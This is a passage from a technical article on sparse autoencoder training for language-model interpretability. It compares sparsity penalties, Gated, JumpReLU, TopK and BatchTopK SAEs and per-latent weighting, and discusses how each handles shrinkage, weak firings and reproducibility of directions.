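where φ′ is the slope of the penalty. What a surviving firing loses depends on how steep the penalty is at f, however large the penalty itself may be. L1 has a slope of 1 everywhere, so it takes λ/2 from every firing. The square root gets flatter as f grows and takes λ/(4√f). An L0 penalty jumps from 0 to λ when a latent becomes active and is flat after that, so it takes nothing.

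The next table uses a different λ for each penalty, chosen so that all five drop firings below 0.5.

| Penalty | λ | Lost from a firing of 1 | Lost from a firing of 4 | Lost from a firing of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: f | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tanh: tanh(f) | 1 | 0.33 | under 0.001 | practically none |
| Logarithm: ln(1 + f) | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Square root: √f | 0.385 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
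| L0: 1 if active | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the alternatives leave strong firings nearly intact and differ mainly in how they treat the weak one. The square root does well because it is very steep near zero, so a small λ is enough to produce the threshold. But that steepness also makes zero a local minimum, however strong the firing, so gradient descent on the activation can get stuck there. The logarithm and tanh penalties in the table do not have this problem.

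### Penalties with a scale of their own

If the units of the activations change, a new λ restores the old result exactly for L1, square-root and L0 penalties. A new λ is not enough for tanh and logarithmic penalties, because they also contain a fixed magnitude at which they start to level off. In the table that magnitude is about 1, so a firing of 4 counts as strong.

The effect of the tanh penalty depends on the units of the activations. If we divide all activations by 10 and lower λ to keep the same firings, the firing of 4 becomes 0.4, where tanh is still almost a straight line, so the penalty behaves much like L1. The firing loses 11% of its magnitude, compared with 0.02% before and 12.5% under L1. If we multiply the activations by 10 instead, every surviving firing lies on the flat part of tanh, and the penalty behaves like L0.

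Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) multiplies each dataset by a single constant so that the average activation has length √D. The penalty is λ·tanh(4f), which is nearly flat above 0.5, and the recommended λ is between 10 and 20. For perpendicular features, this loss is lowest with a threshold of about √λ, or 3.2 to 4.5, and because the penalty is so flat there, firings above the threshold shrink very little. Interference has a standard deviation of about 1 in these units, so the thresholds are about 3.2 to 4.5 standard deviations, close to those that gave the fewest detection errors on SynthSAEBench.

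### Early tests of flatter penalties

A 2024 experiment replaced the L1 penalty with a square-root penalty in SAEs trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70m. At most sparsity levels, the language model predicted text better from these SAEs' reconstructions than from those of L1 SAEs with the same L0, but at an L0 of about 15 the L1 SAEs did better. The length of the reconstructions improved most. In a small sample, the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43, although part of that rise could come from losing weak activations rather than from less shrinkage. Taking the square root twice gave worse results than taking it once.

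With equal λ, the square-root penalty pushes activations toward zero harder than L1 only below 0.25, because the push depends on the penalty's slope. The experimenters expected the crossover at 1, where the two penalties are equal in size. The median activation under L1 was 0.28, so nearly half of the sampled activations were in the range where the square root pushes harder.

Another 2024 experiment, on GPT-2 Small, used the penalty f/(f + 0.2), which approaches 1 as a latent's activation f grows. One of its SAEs had 6% fewer active latents and 30% less squared error than an L1 reference. The loss also included a term that discouraged latents from firing too rarely. Without it, at least half of the latents died and the error was several times higher. With that term and an ordinary L1 penalty, the error was similar to the new SAEs' but about twice as many latents were active, so the new penalty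 also helped.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a less favorable result with tanh. The SAEs reconstructed better at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but people found their latents much harder to interpret. Many more latents fired very often, some on over 10% of inputs, and changing both constants in the penalty over a wide range did not fix this. One theory was that L1 is useful because it penalizes strong activations. If the simplest version of that theory were right, a stronger tanh penalty should have eliminated the frequent latents, but it did not. The researchers set tanh aside, then used it again in the 2025 recipe with a learned threshold. They had not tested most of the recipe's choices separately, so it is unclear whether the threshold solved the earlier problem.

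Flatter penalties do not prevent absorption either. In later experiments, standard SAEs with a logarithmic penalty still merged general features into specific ones, both in a toy model with magnitudes close to 1 and in a small language model trained on children's stories.

### Gated SAEs: one path to detect, another to measure

Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty but prevent it from acting directly on the reported magnitude. Each latent computes two values from the same encoder direction w:

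gate: g = w · (x − b) + e₁

magnitude: m = r × w · (x − b) + e₂

The latent's activation is max(m, 0) if g is positive and zero otherwise. The SAE learns the scale r and the two biases separately, so it can raise its threshold without reducing the magnitude.

The difficulty is training the gate. Its on-or-off output has no useful gradient, so the reconstruction error can't tell it when to open. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a loss with three parts:

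- the squared error of the normal reconstruction, which uses m
- λ times the sum of the positive gate values
- the squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive gate values as if they were activations

The last two parts of the gated SAE's loss together form an ordinary L1 loss. With perpendicular features and λ = 1, a feature firing at 1 gives a gate value of 0.5, as in an L1 SAE. The gated SAE uses only the sign of that value and outputs a magnitude of 1. A feature firing at 0.4 leaves the gate closed. Gated SAEs therefore keep L1's threshold of λ/2 but remove its shrinkage.

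The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values cannot influence the decoder's directions. Unfreezing this copy made results worse. Giving the two paths separate encoder directions also made results slightly worse, despite the extra flexibility.

On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for a similar effect on the model's predictions. The L1 SAEs had 50% more latents to make up for their lower training compute. Human raters found Gated latents at least about as interpretable as L1 latents, but the study was too small to show whether they were more interpretable.

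### JumpReLU: learning where to cut

JumpReLU's loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. It seems impossible to minimize by gradient descent, because on a single input, a tiny change in a latent's threshold θ doesn't affect the loss unless the latent's pre-activation equals θ.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, get around this by looking at the average loss over many inputs. Raising θ slightly drops the few activations that lie just above it, so the average loss changes smoothly at the rate

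(average increase in squared error per dropped activation − λ) × (density of readings at θ)

Training estimates this rate from inputs whose pre-activation falls within a narrow window around the threshold θ. It raises θ if dropping the activations in that window would increase reconstruction error by less than λ on average, and lowers θ if the increase would be larger.

A short calculation shows how this responds to a feature's magnitudes. Suppose the other latents reconstruct their features accurately. Dropping an activation of size θ when the true magnitude is c raises the squared error by c² − (c − θ)². The threshold therefore settles where

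average c among readings at θ = θ/2 + λ/(2θ)

Without interference, a reading of θ equals the true magnitude, and the solution is √λ, as in the detection section. With interference, some readings at θ come from inputs where the feature is off and c is zero. These lower the average and raise the threshold, most of all for rare features. Learned thresholds can therefore depend on both how often a feature fires and how its magnitudes are distributed.

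A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains few readings, while a wide one includes readings that carry little information about the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a width of 0.001 on activations with a mean squared length of 1, equivalent to about 0.03 on SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a width of 1 on that benchmark, and the 2025 Anthropic recipe uses 2 in nearly the same units. JumpReLU results from different groups may therefore reflect quite different training.

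The original method uses the L0 penalty only to adjust the thresholds. All other parameters are trained on reconstruction error alone, so the penalty doesn't shrink activations that are above the thresholds. In Anthropic's version, the sparsity penalty also trains the encoder and decoder.

### TopK and BatchTopK: a budget instead of a price

An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, so the number of active latents depends on λ. TopK sets that number directly, which implies a range of equivalent λ values. If an input has readings of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2 and k is 4, TopK keeps the same four readings as an L0 penalty with any λ between 4 and 25. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives this relationship formally. TopK corresponds to a separate λ for each input, and BatchTopK to one λ for the whole batch.

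Neither budget penalizes the size of the activations it keeps. But values below the cutoff don't affect TopK's main loss, so training doesn't make them accurate. Gao and colleagues tested this by changing k after training. Raising k slightly reduced the error, but raising it far above the training value increased the error sharply. When a weakly active feature misses the cutoff, its value may therefore be unusable. Adding a second loss, with 4k active latents and one eighth the weight of the main loss, fixed the problem but made the SAE slightly worse at the original k.

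Latents that are repeatedly not selected stop receiving gradients and can die. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes the usual remedy, an auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. This loss should matter most for weak features, since their latents are selected least often.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* sets the fixed threshold used after training by averaging the smallest surviving activation in each batch over many batches, so no gradient adjusts it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK's threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected. JumpReLU's average threshold rose, and its thresholds also varied more between latents. They suggest that this adjustment of the thresholds is one reason JumpReLU copes better with a high L0. A single threshold can be too low for some latents and too high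 for others in the same SAE.

### A weak firing in a crowded input

Suppose a feature fires with magnitude 2 in two inputs. In the quiet input, one other feature fires, at 5. In the crowded input, four others fire, at 5, 6, 7 and 8. All feature directions are perpendicular. The L1, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs each have a threshold of 1, and k is 4.

| Method | Reported magnitude, quiet input | Reported magnitude, crowded input |
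|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gated | 2 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | 2 | 2 |
| TopK | 2 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, both inputs in one batch | 2 | 2 |

TopK leaves two slots unused on the quiet input, and BatchTopK can give one of them to the crowded input. If both inputs in the batch were crowded, there would be eight slots for ten firings, and both weak firings would be dropped.

In real inputs, crowding also increases interference. For a SynthSAEBench feature that fires on 1% of inputs at a magnitude of 4.8, the threshold with the fewest errors is about 3.1 on an activation of length 23 and 3.8 on one of length 33. A fixed threshold is the same for both, while TopK's cut-off rises in crowded inputs, but probably by too much. If the difference in length reflects the number of firings, the shorter activation has about 23 and the longer one about 47. With k = 34, even an SAE wide enough to represent every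 feature would add at least 11 false alarms to the first and miss at least 13 firings in the second.

JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK also pass false alarms through at full size. L1's shrinkage partly protects against this, because a false reading just above the threshold comes out close to zero. The table compares the two errors for a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, with exponential magnitudes averaging 3.4 and s = 1. The best estimate in the table allows for the chance that the feature is off. Both latents have a threshold of 3.4, which is about the best for detection.

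| Reading | Best estimate of the magnitude | JumpReLU output | ReLU output with a bias of −3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 8 | 4.6 |

JumpReLU overestimates just above the threshold because nearly half of the readings there are false positives. By a reading of 5, almost all are genuine and JumpReLU's output is close to the best estimate, while the ReLU latent's output is still far too low. JumpReLU is the better compromise for widely spread magnitudes because it passes the reading through.

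### Results on language models

The published comparisons mostly favor the methods without shrinkage. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and found that, at the same L0, TopK had less error than L1 and about the same error as Gated. They also found that simple text patterns describing when a latent fires had over 1.5 times the recall for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

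Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on three layers of Gemma 2 9B using 8 billion tokens. They measured how much worse the language model's predictions became when a reconstruction replaced the real activation. At the same L0, JumpReLU did better than Gated and as well as or slightly better than TopK. Human raters found latents from all three types similarly interpretable.

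*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that BatchTopK had lower error than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma, it had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at an L0 of 16. BatchTopK lets L0 vary between inputs, and it activated a single latent on some and more than 80 on others.

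None of these studies reports results separately for weak and strong firings. Squared error mostly reflects strong firings, so a method could score better in these comparisons while missing more of the weak ones. Measuring the effect on the model's predictions helps somewhat, since a weak feature might affect them, but that measure is also a single average.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, much like Anthropic's tanh SAEs. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 79. But 79 latents firing that often would account for at least 8 of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found them less interpretable than average, and acknowledge that changing the loss to remove them might bring JumpReLU's results back towards those of Gated SAEs. Part of JumpReLU's advantage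 may therefore depend on these latents.

More recent work has not settled on one replacement. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty as its main method for the Qwen3 models, citing the earlier comparisons. *SoftSAE* (2026) lets k vary between inputs and penalizes the average k when it rises above a threshold. This threshold is slightly below the target average, because SAEs trained without the margin activated too many latents when in use.

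*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds two penalties to TopK training. One is an L1 penalty on the latents that TopK did not select. This avoids directly shrinking the selected activations, but it would further reduce a weak activation that had just lost its slot to stronger ones. The other is the ratio of the activations' sum to the square root of their sum of squares. Doubling every activation leaves this ratio unchanged, so the penalty does not shrink them as a group.

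The ratio does affect individual activations, though. If three latents have activations of 1, 4 and 16, its gradient pushes the first two down and the third up. Activations shrink if they are below the sum of squares divided by the sum, which is 13 here, and grow if they are above it. This penalty would therefore exaggerate the differences between widely spread magnitudes, and the activation of 4 would shrink only because a stronger feature was present.

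### Adjusting the penalty for each latent

Chaudhry and colleagues keep the L1 penalty but weight it separately for each latent, aiming to solve both shrinkage and what they call feature starvation, where latents stop firing and never recover. They argue that starvation comes from overlapping directions. When directions overlap, a plain L1 penalty can let a small change in the input cause a large change in the ideal activations, which a one-layer encoder cannot track. Adding a small penalty on the sum of squared activations makes the ideal activations change more smoothly.

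The weight on each latent's L1 penalty is

weight = √(reference / the latent's average activation)

The average covers all inputs, including those where the latent is off, and the reference is the mean of these averages over the top 5% of latents. Weights are limited to between 0.01 and 10. The idea comes from the adaptive Lasso, a statistical method that penalizes a coefficient less when its initial estimate is large.

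This weighting helps strong features at the expense of weak ones. If two features fire equally often, one at magnitude 16 and the other at 1, the weaker one gets four times the weight. A penalty that shrinks each strong firing by 0.1 (0.6%) would shrink each weak one by 0.4 (40%). Plain L1 would shrink the weak firing by 10%. Rare features also get heavier penalties, up to the limit of 10.

In the Pythia-70m SAEs, the paper's weights can't nearly remove the penalty from consistently active latents, although the paper says they do. The top 5% there is 205 latents, and no latent's average can exceed 205 times that group's mean, so no weight can fall below 0.07. A latent whose average equals that mean has a weight of 1, the same as in plain L1. Some shrinkage also remained. At an L0 of about 128, the reconstructions had 0.876 of the original magnitude, compared with about 0.92 for an unbiased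 SAE with the same explained variance.

Elsewhere the paper attributes the more even use of latents to heavier penalties on highly active features, although the formula does the reverse. The squared penalty is larger for strong activations, but at the strength used it lowers them by only 0.02%.

Whatever the reason, the adaptive SAEs usually kept more latents alive than TopK:

| Language model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
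|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70m, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70m, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

TopK reconstructed better in every row, and by a wide margin on Llama. The comparison of dead latents puts TopK at a disadvantage, because Chaudhry and colleagues left out its usual auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without their precautions, but only 7% died in a 16-million-latent SAE trained with them.

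The paper's synthetic test does not show how the method handles a wide spread. Every magnitude is drawn uniformly between 1 and 3, so the coefficient of variation is only 0.29 and there are no weak firings. All features also share the same distribution and fire equally often, which makes the ideal weights equal, so the effect of penalizing weak features more doesn't show up. The test does vary how much the feature directions overlap. With very high overlap and an L0 of about 32, the adaptive SAEs explained 66.5% of the variance, compared with 54.7% for TopK, and 41% of their latents died, compared with 96.5% for TopK.

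### Why a magnitude penalty can help with directions

The evidence in this section so far is against penalizing magnitude, except that the penalty protects against false alarms. Earlier sections described two other findings in its favor. L1 SAEs had the best MCC on SynthSAEBench at high spread, and adding a small L1 penalty to TopK made its most important latents far more reproducible.

The slope rule may explain why both effects can have the same cause. In the earlier parent-child example, a child latent along the wrong direction d_c − d_p reconstructs the data as well as one along the true direction d_c. The wrong direction requires the same number of active latents but larger activations. This table shows how much higher its penalty is when parent and child fire equally strongly.

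| Penalty | Both features at 1 | Both features at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 71% higher | 71% higher |
| Logarithm: ln(1 + f) | 43% higher | 20% higher |
| Square root | 30% higher | 30% higher |
| Tanh: tanh(f) | 22% higher | no difference |
| L0 | no difference | no difference |

A penalty can favor the true direction here only if it keeps rising with the activation, but this also causes shrinkage. A tanh penalty stops favoring the true direction at exactly the activation strengths where it stops causing shrinkage. Anthropic's researchers may have partly suspected this when they wondered whether L1 needs to penalize strong activations, although nobody has tested the connection.

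JumpReLU provides a useful check, because it replaces TopK's budget with a price but still puts no penalty on magnitude. If the lack of such a penalty causes the poor reproducibility, JumpReLU should do little better than TopK. Delisle and Tan report the share of the 50 most important latents that had a close match in another training run:

| Language model | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 11.5% |
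| Pythia-160M | 9.0% | 14.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 12.0% |

Plain L1 SAEs had rates of at least 95%, so the slight improvement with JumpReLU fits the explanation.

The two goals conflict less than the first table in this section suggests. In an L1 SAE, λ has to control both sparsity and directions, and a threshold of 3 requires λ = 6, which subtracts 3 from every firing. If TopK controls sparsity, the L1 penalty only has to break ties between equally good reconstructions. With λ = 0.1, it would subtract only 0.05 from a firing of a perpendicular feature. That is 10% of a firing at 0.5, but interference would usually hide a firing that weak anyway.

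### Choosing a method for a purpose

JumpReLU and Gated SAEs are the most suitable for estimating how strongly features fire. Both use a separate threshold for each latent and don't subtract anything from the values that exceed it. BatchTopK is nearly as suitable if the features have similar strengths and frequencies, because one shared threshold then works for all of them.

JumpReLU has the best mechanism for detecting weak firings because its thresholds can adapt to each feature. However, an encoder that processes the activation more than once is likely to help more than any change of penalty. TopK is a poor choice when the number of active features varies a lot, but it controls L0 exactly, which makes it convenient for comparing SAEs at the same sparsity.

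JumpReLU and BatchTopK are good choices for low reconstruction error at a given average L0. BatchTopK is easier to set up because the user sets the average L0 directly, while JumpReLU requires searching for the right λ or using an automatic controller.

If the aim is to find directions, especially ones that recur between training runs, the evidence favors some penalty on magnitude. L1 alone is the simplest option, but TopK with a weak L1 penalty distorts the magnitudes less. It is also possible to train with L1 and change the activation function afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE trained with a low L1 penalty, then used with TopK or a fixed threshold, sometimes reconstructed better than one trained with a higher penalty to reach the same sparsity. The lower penalty causes less shrinkage, and the later cut-off removes the extra weak activations, including any genuine ones.
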